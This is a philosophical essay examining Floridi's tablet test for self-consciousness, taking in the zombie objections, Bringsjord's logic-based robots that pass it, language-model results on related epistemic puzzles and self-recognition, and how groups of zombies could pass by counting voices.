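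Floridi needs the premise that true self-consciousness would require phenomenal consciousness, and he could cite Bringsjord for it. In a paper with colleagues, Bringsjord accepts this premise but also holds that no machine can have phenomenal consciousness. He therefore concludes that his robots, which pass the tablet test, are not truly self-conscious and only reproduce the logical structure of self-consciousness. So although he shares Floridi's premise, he disagrees with him about what a correct answer proves.

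Their disagreement reveals a difficulty in the whole argument. If self-consciousness means something modest, such as being able to identify oneself as the speaker and revise one's answer accordingly, then a pass is good evidence of it, but it's doubtful that it brings experience with it. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, makes roughly this distinction between the awareness that belongs to experience and the ability to take a stand on how things are and revise it for reasons. If self-consciousness instead means something richer that includes experience by definition, then anything self-conscious has experience, but the guard can no longer tell from an answer whether a player is self-conscious.

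Floridi's reply to Dretske depends on this. He says that passing proves you know that you know you are not a zombie, which implies that you know it, and therefore that you are not one. Strictly, though, the player has learned only that he is not mute. To conclude that he is not a zombie, he has to add that no zombie could have found this out in his place. Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, writes that he seems to know directly that he is aware, even though he finds only objects and their properties when he tries to attend to his awareness. The game bars players from using any such direct knowledge, so the player's conclusion depends entirely on the claim that zombies fail.

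### The zombie that passes by definition

A standard zombie passes the tablet test, since by definition it behaves exactly as its conscious twin does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes G. F. Stout, who argued in 1931 that if experience has no effect on the physical world, human bodies would have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism even without any experience. Stout thought this incredible, but anyone who accepts that such a world is possible must accept that it could contain prisoners who pass the test.

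The zombie's answer, "I took an innocuous tablet", would even be true. It is about a tablet rather than an experience, so it avoids the dispute among philosophers over whether a zombie that exclaims over its coffee is mistaken, lying or saying nothing true or false.

Floridi's best reply is that he set out to answer Dretske, whose zombies are not the standard ones. Dretske's zombies are not conscious of facts, among other things. If a zombie is not conscious of the fact that it spoke, perhaps it can't reason from that fact. This helps only if a zombie can't use a fact it is not conscious of, but Floridi himself lets zombies reason from what they see and hear. Dretske also leaves the behaviour of his zombies open, saying that some might groan, hold their heads and take aspirin, depending on how we imagine them.

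So the reply succeeds only for the kind of zombie Floridi describes. If you pass, you know that you are not one of those, but you haven't ruled out being a standard zombie, which is the kind most people who worry about zombies have in mind.

### A tag on one's own voice

Even Floridi's zombie might pass the tablet test if it could label its own speech. It could send a copy of each speech command to its auditory system and mark any sound that matches the copy as its own.

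Nervous systems do part of this job with corollary discharges, which are copies of motor commands sent to the senses. In a singing cricket, this signal reduces the hearing system's response to the cricket's own chirps, so that they don't drown out other sounds. In people, the auditory cortex responds less to their own voice while they are talking than to a recording of the same words. Some researchers think the voices that people with schizophrenia hear result from a failure of this signal, which would leave them unable to recognise their inner speech as their own. We don't know whether crickets experience anything, but the signal can be explained by nerve cells and their connections alone.

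Feedback from the body would also be enough to pass. Bringsjord and colleagues describe how a robot might perceive that it has spoken by combining what it hears with other signals, such as the vibration of an artificial larynx. Their simulation skips that process and gives the robot its result, a first-person statement that it has just said "I don't know", from which the robot works out the rest by logic. Dretske points out that zombies also have limbs in particular positions, get tired muscles and lose their balance, so information about the state of one's own body doesn't distinguish us from them. A zombie should therefore be able to detect the vibration in its own throat when it speaks.

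Floridi could answer with Perry's argument. A tag marks a sound as coming from a particular throat, and the zombie would still have to know that the throat is its own. A second tag would raise the same question. But this regress applies to names and descriptions that a thinker has to match to itself, and a tag need not work like that. A cricket doesn't have to work out which cricket is singing, because the signal runs only from its own song circuits to its own ears. If the tag leads directly to a correction of the zombie's own answer, it does what Perry's "I" state does.

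Floridi could also reply, as he does about machines and the drink test, that building in the answer to a single game is only a trick. This has some force against a robot whose programmers give it the crucial premise, but less against a general signal that covers everything the agent does, since such a signal would also work for the raised arms. Floridi might then say that an agent with so general a capacity is self-conscious after all and was never a zombie. If so, engineers could build self-consciousness out of copied commands, and the claim that self-consciousness brings experience with it would look weaker.

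### The word "you"

Floridi grants his zombie a full and intelligent command of language, including questions whose meaning depends on who is asked, but he doesn't discuss whether this already gives it what it needs to pass. So when the guard looks at A and says "Which tablet did you take?", a zombie in A's place understands that the question is about A's tablet and answers with A's mouth. If it couldn't connect "you" with its own answering, it would stay silent or answer the questions that the guard puts to B.

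Once it can do this, it can reach the solution without ever thinking "I":

1. The guard put the question to A.
2. A voice answered.
3. Prisoners answer only the questions that the guard puts to them.
4. So A answered, so A is not mute, so A took an innocuous tablet.

B, C and anyone else listening who knows the rules can also go through these steps. Floridi calls a player's state externally inferable when the surroundings contain all the information about it and the player has to supply only logic. A's state is externally inferable once A has spoken. Floridi accepts that zombies can win games about such states, and that a zombie Z can know that Z is in some state, so nothing obvious prevents the zombie from announcing the result. He also cannot insist that it say "I" instead of "A", because he says that the player's wording does not matter, and a fluent speaker would know that A normally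 refers to A as "I".

His best reply is that nobody asks A a second time. B also knows by now that A took an innocuous tablet, but says nothing because the guard didn't ask him. As far as the zombie can tell, it is in the same position as B. It has heard a voice reply to the guard and has no more reason than B to add anything. A player has reason to correct "Heaven knows" only if he recognises it as his own statement.

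This is a good reply, but it leaves the test with little to detect. A moment earlier, the zombie treated the guard's question as one for it to answer, and "Heaven knows" did not settle the question. If the guard repeated the question, as he does in the simultaneous fez game, the zombie would answer correctly. The only difference would then be that the human corrects himself without a prompt, and a tired or incurious human might not.

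### An answer that nobody can get wrong

The last difficulty is that a player that always tries to say "I took an innocuous tablet" will never say anything false, because a muting tablet would stop it from speaking. It doesn't need to understand the sentence to do this. The same policy is risky in the fez game, where a prisoner who always says "red" will eventually be given a blue fez and be killed for answering wrongly.

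Before speaking, a thoughtful player doesn't know which tablet he took, but he can see that if he manages to say "innocuous" he will be right. He could therefore win at once, without first admitting ignorance or listening to himself. Floridi assumes that A can at first report only that he doesn't know, and overlooks this shorter route.

Floridi can fairly reply that he is testing for knowledge, and the parrot doesn't know which tablet it took. Dretske similarly argued that a belief does not count as knowledge merely because it cannot be false. The winner is also supposed to be able to explain how he found out, so Bringsjord's human tester rejects any answer that comes without a proof. This requirement excludes the parrot, but only by demanding more than the right answer. Even then, if the guard always plays the same game, a player could memorise the whole performance, including the "Heaven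 knows", the pause, the correction and the explanation.

The test would work better if the prisoners gave their first answer by voice and their final answer by pressing one of two buttons, marked "innocuous" and "muting". Muted players could then give a final answer too, and it could be wrong. If each player's tablet were drawn at random from the five, a player who always pressed "innocuous" would be right three times in five, while one who tried to speak and noticed whether he had succeeded would be right every time. Floridi's human would do well at this version and the parrot would not. A zombie with a tag on its own voice would still do as well as the human, because it would press "muting" after trying to speak and registering no sound of its own.

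## Robots and programs that pass the tablet test alone

Engineers can build a machine that labels its own speech, as the hypothetical zombie does, and give it the test. In 2005, Floridi expected existing and foreseeable machines to fail. In *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*, Bringsjord (2010) argued that AI could meet this challenge in the foreseeable future. He was defending logic-based AI in particular, in which programs store information as formulas and answer questions by trying to prove things from them.

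The winner's reasoning is a short deduction, which suits such programs. The program has more difficulty establishing one of the premises, that it has just spoken. In the 2010 solution, as Bringsjord and colleagues later described it, the player has to say "I don't know", somehow hear that it has said so, and record what it heard in a form it can reason from.

Floridi replied in the same year that Bringsjord might be right, "Or maybe not." He objected that the argument left out a lot of detail, and that a design that looks plausible on paper can prove unworkable when built. He also said that one success would not be enough. An agent must pass the test regularly, in the view of qualified judges and without specially favourable conditions. Similarly, a person who can read only the texts she has memorised can't really read. He then quoted Bringsjord's admission that logic-based AI could handle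 some self-answering questions, but that neither current nor foreseeable AI could cope with arbitrary questions in ordinary language. Floridi thought this vindicated his caution.

But he did not want to rest his case on those doubts. If somebody supplied the details and the judges agreed that the machine had passed, Floridi's answer was that he had never issued a challenge to AI. He had written in 2005 that the game was a way to check whether anyone had achieved artificial intelligence and artificial consciousness in machines. But in his reply to Bringsjord, he agreed that AI could at best engineer zombies. If such a machine passed regularly, he would have to call it conscious or give up the claim that only conscious players pass.

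### A proof in a simulator

Five years later, Bringsjord and colleagues put the argument into practice, first in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator in which an outside program controls a figure. Three simulated robots share a room with five tablets. The two muting tablets look red to the experimenter, but the robots cannot detect the colour. The experimenter drags a tablet onto each robot, and the robot under test, R3, gets a harmless one.

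The experimenter then types, as a formula, the question of whether R3 knows that it did not take a muting tablet. The program tries to prove that R3 knows this, and fails. R3 jumps in the air to signal that it has a message, which reads "I don't know". The program then receives one more premise, that it has itself just said "I don't know". The experimenter types the same question again, the program finds a proof, and R3 jumps again to report its success.

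To follow the proof, let M be "R3 took a muting tablet" and S be "R3 said 'I don't know' afterwards". Write K*p* for "R3 knows *p*", which here means only that *p* is among the program's stored formulas or follows from them by its rules. An arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Before the question, the program has the following information:

- It is common knowledge among the robots that a robot that takes a muting tablet says nothing from then on.
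- R3 knows that it took either a muting tablet or an innocuous one, and not both.
- R3 knows the order of events, so it knows that it would be speaking after taking the tablet.
- If R3 knows *p* → *q* and knows *p*, it knows *q*. If it knows *p* → ¬*q* and knows *q*, it knows ¬*p*.

All of this would be true whichever tablet R3 had taken, so the first attempt at a proof is bound to fail. Once the program has the extra premise, the proof takes three lines:

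1. K(M → ¬S). This applies the general rule about muting tablets to R3.
2. KS. This is the extra premise.
3. K¬M. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the last rule in the list.

These are the first three steps of the human prisoner's reasoning. R3 needs the either-or premise only to take the fourth step and conclude that its tablet was innocuous.

The program did the deduction, but the engineers supplied line 2 in place of perception. Bringsjord and colleagues say that a real robot would perceive only that the speaker was R3 or somebody who sounded convincingly like R3. The simulated robot has no such uncertainty, because line 2 states that it spoke.

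There is also a gap between lines 1 and 2. The extra premise is strictly "I said it", in the first person, whereas the question is about R3. Bringsjord and colleagues designed their logic to respect Perry's point about "I", so an agent's belief that it itself has some property can't be used to prove that an agent with a particular name has that property. To get from "I said it" to a conclusion about R3, the program therefore needs to know that it is R3, and that isn't among the premises they list. Presumably the link comes from elsewhere in the system, such as the label that ties the program to its figure on the screen. The simulated robot never has to take this step, which is where Floridi's zombie gets stuck.

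The experimenter also had to ask twice, because the new premise did not automatically trigger another proof attempt. Bringsjord and colleagues call this a very slight departure from the 2010 version, but it departs further from the original game, where the prisoner's unprompted correction was the best evidence that he had recognised his own voice.

### Three Nao robots

The second demonstration used three Nao robots, small humanoids made by the company Aldebaran. It went as follows:

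1. The experimenters gave the robots access to the theorem prover and programmed them to talk with a human tester.
2. They tapped each robot on a sensor on its head, in place of giving it a tablet. They had muted two of the robots and left the third able to speak, but none of the robots had this information.
3. The tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?"
4. Each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a muting tablet, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only the third made a sound.
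5. The third robot heard itself, added this to its stored knowledge and tried the proof again. This time it succeeded. It said, "Sorry, I know now!" and explained that it had been able to prove what it had not taken.

The Nao's program responded to the sound of the robot's voice and started the second attempt by itself, without anyone typing in the premise or repeating the question. The prompt now came from the program instead of the experimenter, so the Nao came closer to the human prisoner than R3 did.

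In Floridi's game nobody is mute, and players who heard three different voices could work that out without knowing which voice belonged to whom. The third Nao heard only one voice, from which it could infer only that one of the three robots could speak. To learn anything about itself, it had to treat the voice as its own. It therefore passed the test as a single player.

However, muting the other two robots also made the voice easier to identify. Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain how the robot tells its own voice from another's. The speaking robot would give the right answer even if it assumed that every "I don't know" it heard was its own, because no other robot could speak. A muted robot that worked the same way would hear the speaking robot and wrongly conclude that it could speak too, but it could not say this aloud.

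Giving the robots two buttons for their final answers would expose such a mistake, as well as a gap in the simulation's premises. The premises include that a muted robot does not speak, but not that an unmuted robot that tries to speak will succeed. A muted robot with only those premises could notice its own silence and still be unable to prove that it had taken a muting tablet.

The same laboratory had already dealt with a similar problem in the mirror test. The subject of this test has a mark on its head that it can see only in a mirror, and touching the mark counts as a sign of self-recognition. In a simulation, a robot named Cogito waves left and then right while the figure in the mirror does the same. The engineers had programmed Cogito to treat another agent as its reflection if that agent twice performed the same action as Cogito at the same time. Cogito sees a red mark on the reflection's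 head, infers that it has one too, and wipes it off. A speaking robot could use a similar rule and identify a voice as its own if the voice twice matched its words as it spoke them. This would work among other speakers unless they all said "I don't know" in unison.

The Nao's ability to interpret the question was also narrow. Its software parsed the English sentence, used a dictionary database to sort the verbs into kinds such as knowing and saying, and built the formula to prove. For this step, the engineers supplied the assumptions that a robot swallows any tablet it receives and that the tester wants to know what the robot knows when it answers. The software then took "you" to mean the listening robot, R3. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their robots were weak in language. Their next step was to have the software generate the crucial formulas from conversation.

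This only began to meet the standard Floridi set in 2010. The robots show that the idea works in practice, which answers one of his doubts. But Bringsjord and colleagues describe a demonstration and give no success rate over repeated trials, and they fitted the premises to a single game. To pass regularly, a robot would also have to succeed when the guard changed the drug, the question or the means of answering.

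Bringsjord and his co-authors did not claim to have built a conscious machine. They describe their work as Psychometric AI, which replaces a question such as "Can robots be self-conscious?" with the task of building robots that pass a specific test for self-consciousness. Bringsjord regards all robots as zombies, including the third Nao, which passed a test that zombies were supposed to fail. He thinks engineers can equip zombies to pass such tests, although the paper notes that some of his co-authors may disagree with him.

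### Whether a zombie could write the program

The Naos depended on human programmers, and a programmer has to be conscious, Gobbo and Benini (2015) argue in *Why zombies cannot write significant source code*. They complete the knowledge game's list of players (humans, robots and zombies) by adding conscious machines. All four can represent their surroundings and adapt to them, but only humans, as far as anyone knows, also have phenomenal consciousness and self-consciousness.

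Gobbo and Benini accept that a robot could turn a complete formal specification into code, but say that programmers rarely get one. Even "sort this list" leaves open which sorting method to use, and the best choice depends on the machine and on how disordered the list usually is. A good programmer imagines the program in use, which Gobbo and Benini take to require phenomenal consciousness. She also writes code that is easy to change later, as if she might have to modify it after forgetting how it works. They think this requires self-consciousness, because she is trying to save herself work.

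Neither task seems to need experience. A program can follow a policy of writing clear, well-organised code without feeling any dread of rewriting it, and language models now write programs from informal requests. Gobbo and Benini also describe zombies as performing every action just as humans do, only without awareness. Such a zombie would type the same code as its human counterpart, so their definition contradicts the title of their paper.

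They accept that a group of zombies may pass the last version of the knowledge game, so they consider whether a federation of zombies could also do the programming together. They argue that somebody would have to merge the pieces, which requires at least partial agreement about what the program is for. But zombies who can talk and reason could presumably reach that agreement, so this argument doesn't show that the federation would fail.

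### Language models on related puzzles

Language models might seem better candidates than the Naos because they can handle questions in ordinary language, which Bringsjord had thought AI could not do. Researchers do not appear to have published a study that gives a language model the tablet test, but they have tested language models on muddy children puzzles and on whether they can recognise their own output.

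A language model's correct answer to the tablet puzzle would be hard to interpret, because its training text may have included the solution, which the model could repeat without working anything out. A University at Buffalo course page from 2009, *Floridi (2005) quotes*, reproduces the winning inference almost word for word. The muddy children puzzle is far more widespread, and van Ditmarsch traces it through two centuries of logical and literary publications. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) raises the same problem for a test by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Ed Turner, which looks at how an AI system describes features of consciousness. Such descriptions are better evidence if the system was not trained on similar material.

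*Beyond Memorization* tries to avoid this by changing the puzzles in two ways. It presents three classic stories, including the muddy children, and four new ones, such as gymnasts who know everyone's qualifying result except their own. It also varies what the players know: in half of the 1,400 puzzles, each player knows the status of all the others, and in the rest, of only a random selection. The model plays one of ten characters and has to say whether that character has the property in question.

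When every player sees all the others, a formula gives the answer. If *k* players have the property and the announcement is that at least *q* do, those *k* players first know they have it in round *k* − *q* + 1. When *q* is 1, as in the original puzzle, this is round *k*. A model can apply this formula without tracking what each player knows. When the players have only partial views, no such formula is available, and the model has to eliminate possibilities case by case.

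Five of the nine models, including GPT-4 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52 per cent on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing would give 50. The models were told to answer first and explain afterwards, which may have hurt any that did no reasoning before replying. The other four models' scores, shown below, run from 0 to 1 and average each model's performance on puzzles where the right answer is "yes" and those where it is "no".

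| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The models had little difficulty with the new stories as long as everyone could see everyone else, so they had not simply memorised the wording. All four had trouble when views were partial. With partial views, GPT-5 did worse on the classic stories than on the new ones, perhaps because it reused a familiar solution that no longer applied. Later models may do better, but the design would also suit the tablet test. An experimenter could replace the tablets and voices with something unfamiliar and then change who can hear whom.

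These puzzles don't test whether a model can identify its own words. The prompt in *Beyond Memorization* lists the player's earlier answers, so the model doesn't need to recognise them. In an ordinary chat, the model likewise receives the conversation so far with its own turns marked. In a tablet test conducted by chat, those marks would replace the premise that the engineers gave R3.

Without such marks, language models have done badly at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts at two lengths, about 100 and about 500 words, and then asked every model whether it had written each text. A model could score 90 per cent by always saying no, since it had written only one text in ten, but the average was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones. When the models had to pick the author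 from a list of all ten, they were right about 10–11 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. GPT-5 once ruled itself out, giving as its reason that GPT-5 had not been released yet. On the long texts, the models named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7 per cent of cases, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

The prisoner has an easier task, because he has only just spoken. The models in this study had no record of writing the texts and could go only by style. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes the task as attributing authorship without memory, and includes 600 questions of this sort, each with a 50 per cent chance of guessing right. A person might also fail to recognise a paragraph she wrote years ago, and nobody would doubt for that reason that she was self-conscious.

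A model may also process its own text differently from other models' text, even if it can't say which is its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how widely models spread probability over the possible next words as they read. They spread it less widely when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, even when the models all wrote and read as a pirate or all as a scientist. The proposed explanation is that a model finds its own text both more likely and more familiar. This difference could mark text as the model's own, if the model could use it when answering questions.

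*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closer to the prisoner's situation, because Lindsey questions the model about words it has apparently just produced. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into an answer by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern that represents bread to the model's internal activity before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model's judgement about whether it had meant the word depended partly on its own earlier internal states. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable, and he makes no claim about subjective experience.

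Lindsey's rules are nearly the reverse of those in the knowledge game. He does not count a model as introspecting if it could have worked out its state by reading its own output. The prisoner has to work out his state from his own output because he is not allowed to introspect. A model could therefore do well in Lindsey's experiments but fail the tablet test, or pass the tablet test without introspecting in Lindsey's sense.

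## How a group of zombies passes by pooling its answers

A lone zombie gets stuck in the tablet test because it hears a voice say "Heaven knows" and cannot tell that the voice is its own. Three zombies in one cell can pass without any of them recognising its own voice. Floridi explains how in answering an objection to his test. He had judged the test by prisoner A alone, and a critic could ask what happens if the guard then questions B and C, or questions all three at once. He agrees that zombies would then pass. They know there are only three players, and they hear one voice, then a second, then a third. A muting tablet would have silenced whoever took it, so they can infer that all three took innocuous ones.

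The reasoning is simple subtraction. If *n* players took tablets and a listener has heard *v* of them speak, at most *n* − *v* of them are mute. If three players took tablets and the listener has heard all three speak, none of them is mute.

### One voice at a time

In sequential play the guard asks A first, and A says "Heaven knows". A zombie that only counts voices learns nothing from this, because the guard had only two muting tablets and could not have muted all three players. After B says "Heaven knows", the zombie knows that at most one player is mute. When C says it too, the zombie knows that no player is mute, and C can correct its answer to "innocuous".

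A zombie that also notes whom the guard is asking learns something from every answer. The two kinds of tablet can be distributed among the three players in seven patterns. An eighth, with all three players mute, is impossible because there are fewer than three muting tablets. A's answer rules out the three patterns in which A is mute, B's rules out two more, and C's rules out the last one in which any player is mute.

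Nobody, including C, can know whether C can speak until he tries. In the fez game, C knew the colour of his fez before he had said a word, because A and B could see it and their answers gave him information about it. In the tablet test, A and B show only that they themselves can speak. If anything, this makes it less likely that C can. Had the guard dealt the tablets at random, C would have started with a three in five chance of an innocuous one, and that chance would have fallen to one in three once A and B turned out to have taken two of the three innocuous tablets.

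### All three at once

In simultaneous play, the guard asks all three zombies the question at the same time. In the first round they all say "Heaven knows". Each hears three voices, does the subtraction, and says "innocuous" in the second round. Floridi points out that in simultaneous play no central planner or manager collects the information and organises the players, and this is also true of the zombies. Each does its own count, and the counts agree because all three heard the same thing.

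He says an outside observer should see you and the group of zombies do equally well, since both win in two steps. The steps look the same in the guard's record, but you and the group get from the first to the second in different ways.

| | First step | What the second step rests on | Second step | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious player alone | one "Heaven knows" | he was the one who spoke | "innocuous" | 2 |
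| Zombies, sequential play | three "Heaven knows", in turn | three players, three voices | "innocuous" from C | 4 |
| Zombies, simultaneous play | three "Heaven knows", together | three players, three voices | three times "innocuous" | 6 |

Adding players would not slow the simultaneous group down. Ten zombies with ten innocuous tablets would hear ten voices in the first round and answer correctly in the second. The muddy children need an extra round for every additional muddy child because each has to reason about what the others see and know, whereas the zombies only have to count voices.

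For the same reason, the zombies don't need common knowledge. Each must know the rules and hear the voices, but it doesn't have to know that the others know the rules, are honest or can reason. "Heaven knows" matters only as a sound, so an unrelated word would help the others just as much. A zombie that miscounts spoils only its own answer.

Floridi's word "coordinate" suggests more teamwork than the game requires. The zombies answer the guard within earshot of one another, but they don't divide up the work or send one another messages. Anyone who overheard the answers could do the remaining arithmetic. Once all three have spoken, the tablet test becomes very like the fez game, in which all the information a player needs is available in the room.

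### Why no zombie has to find its own voice

Floridi adds that each zombie still does not know that it has itself taken an innocuous tablet. It knows that all three players have, so it can conclude that A, B and C each took one. It cannot tell which of these conclusions is about itself, but it can still answer "innocuous" correctly because that answer is right for every player.

Perry's supermarket example shows how much easier this is. He had to discover that he was the one shopper with the torn sack. If every shopper's sack had been torn and a loudspeaker had announced it, he could have stopped at once and checked his own cart. He would have needed to know that he was a shopper, but not which one.

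A zombie may not know that it is a player, but it can still do this. It spoke in the first round when the guard questioned the players, and whatever connected the guard's question with its speech then can do so again in the second round, so it needs no new ability to give the winning answer.

The group can also find a reason to speak again more easily than a lone zombie can. In simultaneous play the guard has asked everybody, so no zombie can think the question was meant only for others. Once a zombie knows that all the tablets were innocuous, it knows that every "Heaven knows" is out of date, whoever said it.

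Floridi's account is weaker for sequential play. He writes that C will correct its statement after the third voice, but he doesn't explain why C in particular should do so. All three zombies have heard three voices by then, so if C doesn't know that it is C, it can't tell that the guard is waiting for it. The guard could solve this by repeating the question to all of them. Alternatively, the zombies could adopt the rule that anyone who has the answer says it, and the guard would then hear it three times.

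### What the method relies on

The zombies cannot win by counting unless four conditions hold:

- They know how many players there are, or at least that there are no more than three. If a fourth prisoner might be sitting silently in a corner, three voices would leave his case open. The zombies must also leave the guard out of the count, because two prisoners and a guard make three voices too.
- They share a channel. A zombie has to hear all three voices, including the one that happens to be its own. If the guard put the prisoners in soundproof cells, he would have three lone zombies, each hearing a single voice.
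- They can tell the voices apart. This doesn't mean knowing whose they are, only that there are three of them. Three robots of the same make might sound like one robot if they spoke in unison. In sequential play a zombie could count turns instead of voices, as long as it didn't count A twice for saying "Heaven knows" and then correcting itself.
- They are all in the same state. Three innocuous tablets make a fact about the whole group into a fact about each member.

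Floridi chose the last condition, that all players have equal states, for every version of the knowledge game. He calls this the least informative setting. That is correct for the fezzes, where any other deal would let somebody work out his colour sooner. With the tablets, it is the most informative setting, at least for a group of zombies, because three innocuous tablets are the only deal in which every member can work out from the number of voices which tablet it took.

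### Tablets dealt at random

Floridi doesn't consider other deals in the tablet test, but one can work out how the zombies would do. Suppose that the guard shuffles his five tablets and hands out three. There are ten possible selections:

- All three innocuous tablets make one selection.
- One of the two muting tablets with two of the three innocuous ones makes 2 × 3 = 6.
- Both muting tablets with one of the three innocuous ones makes 3.

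Suppose everyone gives a final answer by pressing a button, "innocuous" or "muting", so that mute players can answer too. Suppose also that every player tries to speak when the guard first asks, so that anyone who is silent must have taken a muting tablet. The zombies didn't need this second assumption when there were three voices, because nobody was silent. A zombie that can only count should press the button that is more likely to be right for a player it knows nothing else about.

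| Muting tablets dealt | Selections out of ten | Voices | Button that each zombie presses | Zombies who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | innocuous | 3 |
| one | 6 | 2 | innocuous | 2 |
| two | 3 | 1 | muting | 2 |

The zombies can work out every member's state from the count in one of the ten possible selections. In the other nine, they know how many of them are mute but not which ones, so they all press the same button and one of them is wrong. Averaged over all ten, a zombie is right 70 per cent of the time. One that always presses "innocuous" is right 60 per cent of the time, and a conscious player who notices whether he has spoken is right every time.

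If the group passes only when all three members are right, zombies who count and then play the odds do no better than zombies who always press "innocuous". Both groups pass in one deal in ten, which falls well short of Floridi's requirement that a player pass regularly.

Bringsjord and colleagues gave their Nao robots one of the deals in which counting fails. A Nao that only counted voices would have heard one and guessed that it was mute, even if it was the one that had spoken.

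### A list with every name but one's own

Zombies who can identify one another by name do much better than zombies who only count. They may recognise each other's voices. If they don't, each can watch the other two players' lips and assign any remaining voice to the remaining name. If A and C speak and B doesn't, every zombie in the cell, including B, can draw up the same list, with A and C recorded as having taken innocuous tablets and B a muting one.

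This works for all ten selections. The guard can ask how many players are mute, which ones are mute, or what B took, and every zombie can answer correctly, in writing if necessary. Each zombie has the complete list of who took what, so they don't have to combine what they know.

The zombies fail on the question "Which tablet did you take?" when they have taken different tablets. To answer it, a zombie has to find its own line on the list, and on Floridi's account it doesn't know which name is its own. If every zombie took the same tablet, it can read any line and be right, so the test doesn't expose this inability.

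How hard the question is depends on how the guard words it. If he asks "A, which tablet did you take?", the answer is on the list under A, and the zombies are only unsure which of them should give it. If he says "you" to all three together, each has to use a different line of the list. The same doubt about "you" came up with the single player. A zombie that can connect "you" with its own name could answer in both cases.

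A group that the guard judges as one player might not need to answer the question in that form. The three zombies could sit at a round table, each with a pair of buttons in front of it, and agree that each will press for the neighbour on its left. Each zombie can see and hear whether that neighbour spoke, so all three answers will be right in every deal, though no zombie has answered for itself. A zombie needs a point of view to find the neighbour on its left, but it also needs one to find the door, and Floridi's zombies can move around as well as anyone. A guard who wanted each prisoner's own answer would call this cheating. He has less reason to object if he is treating the three as a single player, since he doesn't ask which part of a human prisoner's brain worked out the answer.

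### What three buzzers can do

Floridi says that the group should do as well as you, apart from "a lot of spare capacity and redundancy", because each zombie is like you without the consciousness. The spare capacity consists of abilities that the game doesn't require. A zombie can follow an argument, remember its childhood or plan a dinner, but none of these abilities helps it count to three. The redundancy is repeated work, since all three zombies count the same voices when one count would be enough.

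A device without any of this could pass. It has three buzzers of different pitch, and the guard can "mute" a buzzer by cutting its wire. A microphone feeds three filters, one for each pitch, and each filter closes a switch when it picks up its tone and keeps it closed. The three switches are wired in series with a lamp marked "innocuous". The guard asks his question by pressing a button, which sounds every buzzer he has not muted. A second press sends current towards the lamp, which lights only if all three switches are closed. If he has muted a buzzer, its switch stays open and the lamp stays dark.

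The device takes two steps, as the zombies and the conscious prisoner do. Nothing in it represents a buzzer as itself or anything as a tablet. It doesn't even count anything, because its three switches are wired in series, so current flows only when all of them are closed.

Floridi instead concludes from the group's success that we could get close to conscious performance on the tablet test if only we could create systems of zombies. But the test requires far less ability than a zombie has, since a zombie has full command of language and he regarded even one as beyond the machines of his day. The group needs only the other players' voices, and parts much simpler than a computer can make use of them.

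Floridi objects that ready-made answers win only one particular game, and this applies to the buzzers too. If the guard switches to tablets that paralyse the arms, the zombies will notice the change and count raised arms, but somebody will have to rebuild the buzzers. The zombies' spare capacity is therefore useful if the guard varies the game, because it lets them recognise a new case as one in which counting works. But once they have recognised it, they do what the buzzers do.

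### Redundancy that doesn't protect the group

Engineers usually duplicate parts so that a system can keep working when one fails. In one arrangement that NASA describes, a computer carries unpowered spare processors and memories, and switches to a spare when it detects a permanent fault in the unit it is using. In another, three units run at the same time and the system chooses between their outputs by majority vote.

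Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed the voting arrangement for computers that nobody could repair in operation, such as those in space. Three identical units each send a 0 or a 1 to a voting circuit, which outputs the majority value. Suppose each unit works with probability *R*, the units fail independently and the voting circuit never fails. The system works if all three units do, which has probability *R*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*), giving a total of 3*R*² − 2*R*³. If each unit works 90 per cent of the time, the system works 97.2 per cent of the time. Below *R* = 0.5, the system is less reliable than a single unit, because most of the units are likely to be wrong.

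The zombies resemble such a system in being three nearly identical units working on one task, but they combine their voices by a different rule. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a course at the University of Oslo, define a *k*-out-of-*n* system as one that functions if and only if at least *k* of its *n* components do. The voting computer is a two-out-of-three system, while the counting method is three-out-of-three, since hearing two voices proves nothing about any particular player. Rausand also notes in *System Reliability Theory* that when *k* equals *n*, the components form a series structure, like the switches on the way to the lamp, in which every component must function.

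If nobody has taken a muting tablet but each zombie has a one in ten chance of failing to speak, perhaps because it has dozed off, all three speak with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. In the remaining cases the others hear too few voices. If they assume that silence means a muting tablet, they wrongly conclude that somebody took one; otherwise they can't conclude anything. A lone conscious player with the same weakness would speak 90 per cent of the time, and he needs only his own voice. Ten zombies would all speak only about 35 per cent of the time. Adding members makes the counting method less reliable, whereas it makes a voting system more reliable if each member is right more often than not.

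Zombie B has everything that zombie A has, but if A is silent, B can't replace it the way one of NASA's spare processors would replace a broken one. If B speaks a second time, the listeners still haven't heard A. The group needs evidence that A can speak, and only A can provide it. Lyons and Vanderkulk call a system nonredundant if it fails whenever any single element does. By that definition, the part of the group that gathers the evidence has no redundancy.

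The group's only redundancy is in the counting, after the zombies have spoken. Lyons and Vanderkulk noticed that a single voting circuit is a weak point, so in their preferred design each of the three units has its own, and the computer keeps working if one circuit fails. The three zombies likewise each count separately. If one loses track and says "muting" in the second round, the guard can go by the other two.

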